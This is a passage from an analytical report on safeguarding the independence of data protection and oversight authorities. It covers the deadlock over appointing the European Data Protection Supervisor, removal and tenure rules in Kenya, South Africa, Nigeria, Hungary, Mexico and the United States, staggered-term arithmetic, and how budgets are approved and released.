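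South Africa's Act allows terms of up to five years, and the terms of the members who took office in December 2021 appear to end together in late 2026. If the committee is slow to act, every seat on the Regulator could fall vacant at once, whereas in Kenya only one post was at risk.

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, elects the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. By law, the government proposes a candidate, who needs the votes of more than half of all members, and parliament votes without a debate. In practice, the governing parties settle the matter among themselves. Rath (2026, *Mr. Moderat hat das Amt sicher*, "Mr Moderate is sure of the job") reported on 23 June, two days before the vote, that the conservative CDU/CSU had put forward Moritz Hennemann, a law professor, and that its coalition partner, the SPD, would vote for him.

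Parties have often given the post to their own people. Rath lists a former regional chairman of the Greens and former members of parliament from the CDU and the SPD among the earlier commissioners. Hennemann's predecessor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, was an academic who belonged to no party. She took office in 2024 after two governing parties proposed her, and had to give up the post after two years because of her health.

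The coalition had reasons to expect a friendly commissioner. It had considered adding "data use" to the office's title, and many of its members thought Hennemann suited that idea, according to *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (Dachwitz, 2026). At his first press conference, in October, he welcomed GDPR reform but also repeated his predecessor's constitutional objections to the government's intelligence bill, which would remove some of his office's supervisory powers.

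Hennemann's press conference shows that a head who owes the post to a governing party can oppose that party's bill in public. But it is weak evidence, because it came in the first weeks of his term and he risked little by defending his own office's powers. In a parliamentary system the government normally controls the majority that votes, so election by parliament mainly makes the choice more public rather than adding a second opinion. Requiring some opposition votes would add one, but the two sides might never agree.

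### The European Data Protection Supervisor deadlock

The EU has faced that risk since December 2024. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also supervises their use of AI systems under the EU's AI Act, so the dispute over who should head it affects an existing AI oversight body.

Three institutions have a role in appointing the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises all three. The European Commission advertises the post and draws up a public list of at least three candidates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on one candidate for a five-year term, renewable once.

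In 2019 the process was quick. The Council chose Wojciech Wiewiórowski, and about a week later the Parliament's civil liberties committee also chose him, giving him 36 votes to his rivals' 26 and 3, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

His term ended on 5 December 2024. The committee should have heard the candidates to succeed him before then, but the Commission sent its shortlist late and the hearings moved to January, according to Kroet (2025). The caretaker term therefore began before Parliament and Council had disagreed.

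The committee then ranked the four candidates in a secret ballot. Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, received 32 votes and François Pellegrini, a French professor of informatics, received 30, followed by Wiewiórowski with 26 and Anna Pouliou with 11, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. The news site Eunews reported that the member states' ambassadors put Wiewiórowski first and Gencarelli second.

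Neither side gave way afterwards:

- **March 2025:** Talks on 27 March ended in stalemate, as Euronews (2025) reported.
- **April 2025:** Parliament voted again on 7 April and the Council on 8 April, with the same results, according to Stieffatre, in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*.
- **November 2025:** Denmark, which was leading the Council's side, wanted a deal by the end of the year. The two sides had not met since early summer and had no date for another meeting, as Kroet (2025), in *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end*, found.
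- **May 2026:** The office itself stated that the selection was "still ongoing" (EDPS (2026)).
- **December 2026:** The homepage of the EDPS still named Wiewiórowski as Supervisor on 3 December, two days short of two years after his term expired.

Critics objected to an earlier stage, the Commission's shortlist. In March 2025 a think tank and a group of privacy academics wrote to the three institutions, arguing that appointing Gencarelli would violate the Supervisor's independence. He had spent 12 years in data protection management at the Commission, which the Supervisor oversees. *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman* (Kroet, 2025) pointed out that all earlier Supervisors had come from national DPAs.

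Farrell, Korff and Brown (2025), in *Open letter to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen*, wrote that the Commission had published neither its selection criteria nor the names of the selection committee. They also alleged that it had arranged the shortlist to produce a particular winner, and had left out a better-qualified woman and included a less experienced one for appearance's sake. They wanted the institutions to stop the procedure and rerun it from the shortlisting stage, with published criteria and rankings and a named committee.

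The Parliament's second vote also drew criticism. Members had ranked the candidates individually in January, but the later ballot offered only two candidates and followed the positions of the political groups. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a trade union researcher, argued in the Computer Weekly article *Protecting your data in the EU means protecting an independent authority* that this made the choice partisan. She conceded that such flaws didn't necessarily make the procedure unlawful.

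According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission accused of rigging data watchdog appointment*, a Commission spokesperson responded that it had followed its rules for selecting senior officials, judged candidates on merit and found no conflict of interest. Gencarelli had told the committee in January that people can serve different offices loyally. He gave the example of Winston Churchill, who on becoming prime minister turned down a request he had made as a minister a few days earlier.

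The critics' complaint about secrecy is stronger than their claims of a rigged outcome and discrimination. They supported those two claims with impressions and reports from others, and the letter relies heavily on the word "appears". The secrecy complaint needs no proof of motive. If nobody outside the Commission knows the criteria or the panel, nobody can check whether the shortlist was fair. The Commission did not address this in its reply.

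The main issue is that the Commission, the largest body the EDPS supervises, decided which names Parliament and Council could consider. This matters more than Gencarelli's personal integrity, and the Commission should not have that role even if it acts scrupulously. A panel of judges and heads of national DPAs could draw up the list instead. Such a panel might still shortlist a Commission official, who would then supervise a former employer. The same objection applies when a regulator's new head comes from industry, as when Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist.

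Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, achieved little. *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief* (Kroet, 2025) reported an inquiry into the Commission's failure to respond to the concerns. The Ombudsman opened a similar case about the Parliament on 19 December 2025, and *The European Parliament's failure to reply to a letter* (European Ombudsman, 2025) lists that case as settled by the institution in February 2026. The Ombudsman also lists a case about the Council. All three cases concerned unanswered letters, and the Ombudsman can get a complainant a reply but cannot fill the post.

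### What a caretaker term does to the office

Wiewiórowski keeps his full powers as a caretaker, so the harm is less direct and comes from his insecure tenure. A caretaker can lose the post on any day that the appointing institutions agree on someone else, whereas a head within a fixed term is sure of it until a known date unless there are grounds for removal.

Wiewiórowski is also a candidate, so he has to supervise two institutions while they decide whether to keep him. That creates the risk of "prior compliance" that worried the Court of Justice in the German and Austrian cases. There is no evidence that he has adjusted any decision to please the institutions. heise online's *Too critical?* raised the opposite possibility in its title, that he had lost members' votes by being too critical. A caretaker who has read that headline knows that a critical opinion might lose him votes.

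The delay in choosing the next European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was made worse by its timing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, and the Supervisor advises on such proposals. Two months later a senior EDPS official called for a decision on the next head for the sake of the office's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026, *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*).

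On 8 October 2026, Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal commissioner until 2024, wrote that two years of caretaking damages an authority that is supposed to be independent (Kelber, 2026). He was glad that German law had limited his own time as a caretaker to six months.

### Ways to break a deadlock

Joint appointment doesn't have to end in deadlock. In March 2026 the same Parliament and Council appointed a new European Chief Prosecutor, Andrés Ritter, more than seven months before he took office (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Neither institution could hold out for the incumbent, because the prosecutor's term is non-renewable. That can only be part of the explanation, since the two argued for months over the first Chief Prosecutor in 2019, when there was no incumbent.

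The Commission told Euronews that the law sets no deadline for choosing the Supervisor. Adding one would help only if missing it had consequences. Denmark's target of the end of 2025 passed without any for either side.

Under a general 2011 Kenyan law on parliamentary approval, a nominee counts as approved if parliament neither approves nor rejects the nomination by the deadline. Parliament therefore can't block an appointment by failing to act, but the rule favours the President and allows members to let a controversial nominee through without a recorded vote.

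The EU also has a default. According to the Commission, the incumbent "stays in place until the new one is appointed". In this dispute the Council wants the incumbent, so it keeps the Supervisor it prefers until there is a deal. The rule gives the governments no reason to hurry, though there is no evidence that they are delaying on purpose.

Another possible default would combine the two institutions' rankings. Each candidate would get one point for a first place, two for a second and so on, and the one with the lowest total would be appointed. Gencarelli came first in the Parliament's committee and second among the ambassadors, for a total of three points. Wiewiórowski came third in the committee and first among the ambassadors, for four, and neither of the other two candidates could have scored below five. The rule would therefore have ended the dispute in January 2025 by appointing Gencarelli,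 although he was the candidate whose independence the critics doubted most.

Using rankings to break the tie would also invite tactical voting. If the ambassadors had known that rankings would count, they could have put Gencarelli last, behind Pouliou and Pellegrini, which would have left him with five points and made Wiewiórowski the winner. Drawing lots between the two finalists after a fixed period would be harder to manipulate. Both would already have passed a hearing, so this is a more reasonable way to fill a senior office than it may seem. If people don't trust the shortlist, however, no tie-breaker will fix that.

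In Germany, the president of the Bundestag can ask a departing commissioner to stay on for up to six months. Kelber's term ended in January 2024 and he left in July. The Bundestag had elected Specht-Riemenschneider in May, but she did not start until September, so the authority's most senior official ran it after Kelber left. The six-month limit may have pushed the parties to choose a successor sooner. But one coalition controlled both the proposal and the vote, so Germany had no stand-off like the EU's to resolve.

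With a limit, however, a parliamentary majority that dislikes the head can wait until the six months are over. The authority then loses its most experienced person without anyone having to dismiss them.

That tactic is much less effective if a deputy with full powers automatically takes over at once. The EU had such a deputy in 2019. When Giovanni Buttarelli, the Supervisor, died that August, the assistant supervisor, Wiewiórowski, ran the office until his own appointment as Supervisor in December. The EU has since abolished the assistant's post.

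Whether a deputy protects the authority depends on two details. The authority itself should choose the deputy, since a ministry that picks the deputy can get its own candidate into the top job by delaying the permanent appointment. The deputy should also be ineligible for the permanent post in that round, or they will, like Wiewiórowski, be supervising the people who are considering their application. This second rule will sometimes exclude the best candidate, and it would have excluded Wiewiórowski in 2019, when both institutions wanted him.

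For a new oversight body, a six-month limit combined with such a deputy looks safer than the EU's open-ended caretaker term. Neither side's favourite would then hold the post during the talks. The deputy could still open investigations, but may be reluctant to start a long fight with a government or a large company that the next head would have to finish.

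## Setting the term and the grounds for removal

After appointing the head of a DPA, a government can still influence that person through the prospect of a second term or the threat of dismissal. The shorter the term, the sooner the head has to think about reappointment. The rules on removal determine how credible the threat of dismissal is.

### Whether the head can serve again

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) limits the Data Commissioner to one six-year term, so a commissioner who fines a ministry in the fifth year does not risk being denied reappointment.

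South Africa's rule is looser. The *Protection of Personal Information Act* (acts.co.za, 2013) lets members of the Information Regulator serve terms of up to five years, with no limit on reappointment. The National Assembly decides on reappointment by the same committee and vote as for the first appointment, and its parties hold voter data that the Regulator supervises. Because the Act sets terms of "not more than five years", the appointers could also limit a member they distrust to a two-year term.

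Under the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2023), the President appoints the National Commissioner for five years on the minister's recommendation, and can reappoint them once in the same way. A commissioner in a second term has no further reappointment to seek. But the President grants that term after five years of seeing how the commissioner treats the government, so the commissioners who resist it most are the least likely to be reappointed.

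For a body that supervises the government that appoints its head, one long term looks better than two short ones. It gives the head time to use what they have learned and leaves the appointer with one less reward to offer. Renewal does have advantages, because a new head may need a year or two to learn the job, and the prospect of a second term can reward good work as well as obedience. A ban on reappointment also doesn't remove ambition, since a former commissioner may want the same president to make them a judge or an ambassador.

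### Who can end a term early

| | Kenya: Data Commissioner | South Africa: members of the Regulator | Nigeria: National Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Six years, once only | Up to five years, renewable | Five years, renewable once |
| Grounds for removal | Infirmity, breach of the constitution's integrity rules, bankruptcy, incompetence, gross misconduct | Misconduct, incapacity, incompetence | No separate list; the grounds for Council members may apply |
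| Who investigates | Public Service Commission | A committee of the National Assembly | Nobody specified |
| Who decides | The Commission makes a recommendation to the minister | The Assembly, by a majority of all its members | The President, on the minister's recommendation, if the Council rule applies |

In Kenya, removing a commissioner involves fewer institutions than appointing one. Anyone may complain to the Public Service Commission, which investigates and sends a recommendation to the minister for information and communication technology, whose department the commissioner inspects. The commissioner must first receive written reasons and a chance to respond. The removal section doesn't make clear whether the minister has to follow the recommendation. It also gives the National Assembly no vote, although the Assembly had to approve the appointment. A statute could close this gap by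 requiring the Assembly to approve a removal as well.

Removal is harder in South Africa. A committee must find that one of the grounds exists, and then at least 201 of the Assembly's 400 members must vote for removal. No party has held that many seats since 2024. Suspension is the weak point, because the President may order it as soon as the committee starts its proceedings and the Act doesn't limit how long it can last.

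Section 11 of Nigeria's Act lets the President remove a member of the Data Protection Commission's Governing Council if satisfied that keeping the member is "not in the interest" of the Commission or the public. This wording hardly restricts removal, because a president who dislikes a decision can easily conclude that the person who made it no longer serves the public interest. The Act doesn't settle whether the rule also applies to the National Commissioner, who sits on the Council. A president could argue that it does, and the Commissioner could reply that losing a Council seat doesn't end the job of chief executive. The Act also allows the letter of appointment to add other terms and conditions.

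### What counts as incompetence

Abdulrauf finds "incompetence" unclear in the Kenyan Act but describes South Africa's grounds as clearly defined, even though they include the same word. The difference is in the removal procedure. A vague ground is less dangerous when several parties must examine the evidence and vote in public than when a minister receives a recommendation.

South Africa uses the same three grounds for members of some constitutional bodies, as in the *Cultural, Religious and Linguistic Communities Act* (acts.co.za, 2002). They also apply to the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. In September 2023 the Assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove the incumbent, Busisiwe Mkhwebane. Courts had overturned several of her reports, and a committee had found her guilty of misconduct and incompetence after an inquiry of more than two years. Her case suggests that a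 parliament can interpret such grounds reasonably if it has to build a record of evidence first.

Suspension can keep an official from working before any decision on removal is made. In the same case, President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, days after she had sent him questions about a theft at his farm. A High Court set the suspension aside, but the Constitutional Court later upheld it. She had about 16 months of her term left when she was suspended, and she never returned to work. A law could limit this risk by letting a court or a parliamentary vote, rather than the president, impose a suspension, and by making it lapse after a few months.

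Narrower grounds are possible. Before 2012, Hungarian law allowed parliament, by a two-thirds majority, to force the data protection supervisor to resign only for neglecting the duties of the office for more than 90 days, deliberately failing to declare assets or falsifying the declaration, or committing an offence established by a final judgment. A government can't easily stretch such a list to cover a decision it dislikes. The drawback is that the list also protects a head who carries out the duties badly.

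A drafter who wants to keep incompetence as a ground for removal could define it as a persistent failure to carry out listed duties, such as deciding complaints in time, without counting the content of the head's decisions. The head should be able to challenge a finding of incompetence in court before the removal takes effect.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

On a board, the length of the terms also determines how many members one government can choose. Suppose a board has *n* seats, each member serves *T* years, and the terms expire at even intervals. Then *n/T* seats fall vacant each year, and a government in office for *g* years fills *gn/T* seats, a share *g/T* of the board. This is a majority if *g/T* is greater than one half, so *T* must be at least 2*g* to prevent it.

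For a government that lasts four years, terms therefore have to be at least eight years long:

| Board | Seats a four-year government fills | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Five seats, five-year terms | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Seven seats, seven-year terms | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Eight seats, eight-year terms | 4 of 8 | No, but half the votes |
| Nine seats, nine-year terms | 4 of 9 | No |

On an eight-seat board, half the members could control decisions with the chair's casting vote, so an odd number of seats is safer. Re-election is harder to guard against, because limiting a government that stays for eight years to half the seats would require 16-year terms. Even at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, terms are slightly shorter. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one expiring every two years, so a president fills two seats in four years and four, a majority, in eight.

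The GDPR's four-year minimum term does not stop a government with a four-year term from replacing a whole board. South Africa has a similar problem because a parliament there lasts five years, as long as the longest term on the Regulator. According to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, which publishes the South African parliament's papers, the terms of four of the Regulator's five members expired on 30 November 2021. Staggering the terms would spread out the vacancies, though one parliament could still fill every seat.

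For a body with a single head, *g/T* is the chance that the post falls vacant while a particular government is in office, assuming the dates of appointments and elections are unrelated. A Kenyan president elected for five years has a five in six chance of choosing the next Data Commissioner.

The formula assumes that nobody leaves early, but members of the US Federal Trade Commission regularly do. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court describes it as customary for the outgoing chair to give up their seat after a change of president. Lina Khan did so in early 2025, which gave Donald Trump an extra appointment. One such resignation would give the government five seats and a majority on the nine-seat board above, while it would need two to gain a majority on a board with 11 seats and 11-year terms.

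Under Nigeria's Act, a replacement on the Council serves only the rest of the departed member's term. This sensibly keeps the expiry dates evenly spaced, but the government still gets the extra appointment. The formula also assumes that every appointee supports the government that appointed them. It is too pessimistic about independence where the opposition has a say in appointments, and too optimistic where parliament can add seats.

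### How Hungary ended a term by reorganising

A government can avoid the grounds for removal by abolishing the post and creating a similar one. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a term of six years. Hungary then adopted a new constitution, and a transitional provision ended his term when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. A new authority took over the same day, led by Attila Péterfalvi, whom the president had appointed for nine years on the prime minister's proposal.

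Nobody accused Jóri of anything that would have justified removal under the old law. The governing parties had the necessary two-thirds majority in parliament, so the obstacle to removing him was the list of grounds, which the reorganisation bypassed.

The European Commission took Hungary to court. Hungary mainly argued that EU law protected how an authority did its work but gave no individual a right to run it. It said member states could choose the structure of their authorities, so they could also choose a new head when they changed that structure. Hungary added that Jóri disagreed with the new model and had said he would not accept the post. It also argued that the Court could not offer a lawful remedy, because reinstating Jóri would mean dismissing Péterfalvi early, and early dismissal was what the Commission was complaining about.

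In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early. If a state could cut a term short whenever it liked, the supervisor would be under threat of removal throughout the term, which could lead to "prior compliance", a concern the Court had also raised in the German and Austrian cases. As in those cases, freedom from instructions was not enough. The state had to let the supervisor finish the term unless the safeguards in its own law allowed a removal, and Hungary had not used those safeguards.

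The Court accepted that Hungary could restructure its authority. But the old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one had taken over the old one's files, so Hungary should have made transitional arrangements for Jóri to serve out his term. Hungary had made the change in its constitution, but a member state can't use its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

Hungary's best argument, which got no direct answer, was that the hope of a second term or another public post could also make a head eager to please, so the Commission's reasoning would forbid reappointment too. The point about incentives is fair, but the two risks differ in timing. A head knows from the start when reappointment will come up, whereas a government that can reorganise at will can threaten the head after any unwelcome decision.

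The judgment did little for Jóri. According to *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, from Privacy Laws & Business, it implied that he should get his post back, but the Court left the remedy to Hungary, and Péterfalvi stayed. The new head's nine-year term, a strong safeguard on paper, now protected the person the government had chosen. The Commission had more success with the rules for the future. It had objected that the new law offered too many ways to dismiss the head of the authority and gave the president and prime minister a role in dismissal, and Hungary amended the law in April 2012, before the case reached the Court.

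### Mexico and the abolition of INAI

Mexico went further than Hungary by abolishing its DPA without replacing it with another independent one. The National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) had strong formal protection. The constitution made it autonomous and gave its seven commissioners single seven-year terms. The Senate appointed them by a two-thirds vote, subject to the president's objection, and only impeachment could remove them.

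Vacancies did the first serious damage to INAI. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador blocked two appointments, and from April INAI had only four commissioners, one short of the five it needed to hold a session. It could not decide cases until August, when the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four.

In February 2024 López Obrador proposed abolishing INAI and several other autonomous bodies, arguing that they were expensive and duplicated the government's work. Congress passed the constitutional amendment in November, under his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, and a majority of state legislatures approved it. INAI closed in March 2025, ending the commissioners' terms. Its data protection work went to the Anti-Corruption and Good Governance Ministry, whose head belongs to the president's cabinet.

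No tenure rule in national law can stop a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. The Hungarian judgment had force because it came from a court outside the country, applying law that Hungary's parliament could not change. Mexico also made an international commitment in 2018, when it joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention and the protocol that requires supervisory authorities to act "in complete independence". But no international court enforces that protocol as the EU's court enforces EU law.

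Tenure rules can still make a reorganisation less useful as a way to remove members. The statute could provide that if another body takes over the work, serving members move to it and keep their terms. Mondaq describes a similar arrangement for staff in Nigeria in 2023, when the Commission inherited the officers of the Bureau it replaced. A statute could also delay any abolition until after the next election, or entitle members to their salary for the rest of the term. A later parliament can repeal any of these clauses, but it has to do so openly, and it can no longer present the loss of a troublesome commissioner as a side effect of reorganisation. These clauses would not have saved INAI, because abolishing it was the government's stated aim.

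### The 2025 removals in the United States

The United States has no general DPA, but two federal bodies do some of what a DPA would do. The FTC enforces privacy promises and consumer law against companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews how the government's counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. In 2025 President Trump removed members of both without alleging wrongdoing.

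On 21 January 2025 the White House personnel office emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, it dismissed them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). A third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, lost her seat at the same time (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). This left one Republican on a board of five, too few for a quorum. In an interview published by Just Security, LeBlanc mentioned that there was concern in Europe because an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

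LeBlanc and Felten sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declared in May that both were still members and that the president could dismiss them only for cause. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Felten's had expired in January 2025, but the law let him stay for up to a year as a caretaker, and the judge held that he had the same protection during that time.

The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended this ruling in July. For the court, the question was whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members at all. It put the case on hold when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the FTC case (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Justice Department argued that the PCLOB's statute contained no clear protection (MLex, *DOJ tells appeals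 court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections*, 2025). A legislature should therefore write the grounds for removal into the law and never rely on a fixed term to imply security of tenure.

The FTC's statute did have such a clause. The agency's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same clause.

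On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the clause violated the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC's commissioners exercise executive power because the agency makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court.

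Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also questioned why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The Court had ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on the same day because of the central bank's distinct history. The vote was five to four, according to Ballotpedia.

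The majority's argument resembles the democratic objection that Germany raised unsuccessfully at the EU Court of Justice. EU law requires a protection for DPAs that the US constitution now forbids for agencies like the FTC. A drafter needs to check who has final authority over a tenure clause before copying it from one system to the other.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president will be able to remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court left open how much protection Congress can give to offices that exercise no executive power. The PCLOB might qualify for protection because it reviews and advises but can't impose fines, though its members would still have to show that their statute protects them. Members of an American AI oversight body probably couldn't be protected from removal if the body could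 penalise developers, but they might be if it only tested models and published the results.

Congress can still restrain a president through procedural rules. The research service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for a president to use a commission against opponents, but would do much less to keep the commission working. As the PCLOB's loss of its quorum showed, a president who wants no oversight can dismiss enough members to stop a board from acting and then nominate no replacements.

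## Securing the state budget

A government that can't dismiss a regulator may still be able to deny it the money to hire investigators. Funding an oversight body from the state budget involves four decisions, often made by different people: how much to propose, how much to approve, when to release the money, and how to spend it. A statute that gives parliament the vote on the budget covers only the approval.

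| Decision | Kenya | South Africa | How it can weaken the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing the amount | The Data Commissioner sends a request to the Treasury | The Regulator drafts estimates, which go into the justice ministry's budget | A ministry cuts the request before parliament sees it |
| Approving it | The National Assembly | Parliament | Parliament votes too little, or ties the money to harmless work |
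| Releasing the cash | The Treasury, through a department of the information and communication technology (ICT) ministry | The justice department | The money arrives late or in small pieces |
| Controlling its use | The Data Commissioner, within the approved headings | The Regulator's chief executive, within a budget the minister approves | A ministry refuses permission to hire, travel or buy equipment |

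Officials can use any of these powers without mentioning a case. If a ministry trims the body's request, members of parliament vote on a figure without learning what the body said it needed. If the Treasury releases cash late, the body postpones inspections and may end the year with money left over, which the Treasury can then cite as proof that the budget was too generous.

### Kenya's budget since 2020

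Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's first Data Commissioner, asked for 50 million Kenya shillings (KSh) for her first year and received KSh 11 million, about US$100,000, according to the Nairobi newspaper The Standard. She had wanted to recruit senior managers and train staff in security. The chair of the Senate's ICT committee, which did not control the money, called the sum insufficient for an office that would have to deal with Google and Facebook.

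Kassait put the need for the following year at KSh 680 million. Within months her estimate had grown to at least KSh 1.3 billion for one year and KSh 3.6 billion over three, according to a later report in The Standard. The Office then had ten employees, and the Public Service Commission had approved 92 posts. A technology executive interviewed by the paper wondered where so much money would come from. His question was reasonable, because any public body has a reason to ask for too much, and a finance ministry can easily dismiss an estimate that nearly doubles in less than a year.

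The Office's budget grew. *Low funding, enforcement impeding Kenya's data control* (Lawi, 2024) reports that the government allocated KSh 270 million in 2022/23, which KIPPRA, a Kenyan state research institute, considered far too low by international standards. That criticism was out of date when it appeared in August 2024, because the Office had received KSh 857 million from the state in 2023/24 and drawn another KSh 50 million from its own registration fees.

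Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had a budget of KSh 860.3 million (about US$6.7 million) in 2024/25 and reported spending 99.9% of it, according to the accounts published with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). The state contributed KSh 810.3 million, 5.4% less than the year before. Kenyan consumer prices rose by roughly 4% in that time, so the grant bought about 9% less. Inflation hardly matters to a comparison with the KSh 11 million of 2020 because the increase since then is so large.

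By 2025 the Office had about 100 staff, including 12 recruited that year. It still missed some targets for lack of money. For example, it had planned to take its public awareness programme to all 47 counties but reached 22.

A supplementary budget during the year added KSh 42 million for awareness campaigns, almost exactly what the Office spent on investigations and enforcement in the whole year, excluding salaries. The Office may well have asked for the money, since it was behind on its campaigns. But a government could steer a regulator the same way, by funding campaigns generously and investigations sparingly.

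The Auditor-General gave the accounts a clean opinion but listed two breaches of the law. People with disabilities made up about 2% of the staff, below the 5% the law requires, and the Office had not set up a climate change unit. Neither finding concerns misuse of money, so the government can't use the audit to argue that the Office wastes its budget.

However, the accounts show a surplus of KSh 44.2 million for a year in which the Office spent almost everything it had. The surplus arose because the Office bought equipment and software for KSh 97.5 million, and accounting rules spread that cost over several years. A finance minister who looked only at the surplus might conclude that there was money to take back.

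The next plan, which Kassait launched for 2025–2029, is far more ambitious, with an estimated cost of KSh 12.64 billion (Kenya News Agency, *ODPC unveils 5-year strategic plan*, 2025). That is about KSh 2.5 billion a year, almost three times the 2024/25 budget. If the budget stayed at its 2024/25 level for five years, the Office would be KSh 8.3 billion short.

Kassait described the available resources as "becoming narrower" and hoped to cover part of the gap through project funding and collaboration with industry. Industry support could compromise the Office's independence, because the Office inspects companies that handle personal data. In 2024/25, outside donors gave KSh 6.1 million towards its Data Privacy Day event. This was under 1% of the Office's income, but the accounts don't name the donors. A regulator that accepts donations should at least name the donors and refuse money from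 anyone it is investigating.

### When Kenya's money arrived

Kassait complained in the accounts about delays in the Treasury's release of funds, which pass through the ICT ministry's State Department. Kenya's financial year began on 1 July 2024, but the first transfer did not arrive until 14 August. Transfers then followed about once a month, and the last reached the Office on 30 June 2025, the final day of the financial year.

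At the start of the year the Office had KSh 26.5 million in its operating account, enough for about six weeks of staff costs or 11 days of average total spending. It could pay its employees while it waited, but would have struggled to pay for much else, such as inspection trips.

The extra KSh 42 million came even later, in three equal parts with the last three transfers, starting on 7 May. The final part arrived on the last day of the financial year, so the Office could hardly use it for new campaigns that year. The high spending rate therefore shows that the Office could use up its budget, but not that it could spend the money when it was most useful.

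Late payment also makes the Office dependent on a ministry it supervises. The ICT ministry passes on the Office's money, and its minister receives any recommendation to remove the Data Commissioner. A commissioner waiting for a transfer has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the ministry, even if its officials never delay a payment on purpose. The accounts describe the Office as an "Independent State Office under the Ministry".

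### South Africa's budget and who determines it

South Africa's Information Regulator enforces both data protection and access-to-information law, so its budget has to cover both. It had about 27 million rand in 2018/19. Its small early budget drew criticism, but Collen Weapond, one of its members, told ITWeb that a new body needs little money at first and more as it grows. The Regulator also planned to borrow staff from government departments. Borrowing staff saves money, but it can leave investigators loyal to a department they may have to inspect, as in Austria.

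The Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) gives more recent figures:

| Financial year | Budget | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | R110.9 million | – |
| 2025/26 | R135.7 million | +22.4% |
| 2026/27 | R140.3 million | +3.4% |
| 2027/28 (planned) | R145.9 million | +4.0% |
| 2028/29 (planned) | R150.5 million | +3.1% |

The 2026/27 budget is more than five times that of 2018/19. South African prices rose by roughly 40% over the same period, so in real terms the budget is between three and four times as large. Most of the growth may now be over. If inflation matches the central bank's 3% target, the 2028/29 budget will buy only about 1% more than the 2025/26 budget.

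Salaries take up R108 million of the Regulator's R140.3 million budget for 2026/27, which makes it sensitive to small cuts. A 10% cut would take away R14 million. If the Regulator kept all its staff, most of that would have to come from the R29 million for goods and services, reducing it by almost half.

According to the Regulator's plan, court challenges could also deplete its budget, and it has too little money to defend its decisions. Its whole allocation for legal services in 2026/27 is R1.9 million, according to vulekamali's *Information Regulator*, a page on South Africa's public budget data site. A large company could spend more than that on one case. It could gain from suing even if it expected to lose, because the Regulator would have less money left to pursue anyone else.

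A bigger budget doesn't immediately produce a bigger staff, either. DispatchLIVE's *Protection of Personal Information Act grace period coming to an end* (2021) reports that the Regulator was trying to fill 43 posts that year, and that its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, admitted the pay was too low to attract specialists from private practice. Empty posts leave money unspent, which can make a regulator look overfunded when its salaries are too low.

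Descriptions of the Regulator differ on whether Parliament or a minister sets its budget. The founding statute appears to give this power to Parliament. Under section 52 of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (Acts Online, 2013), the Regulator receives the sums that Parliament "appropriates annually" as necessary for its work, along with certain fees. The chief executive is responsible for the accounts, which the Auditor-General audits each year. The *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* (Acts Online, 2000) contains a similar rule on money from Parliament.

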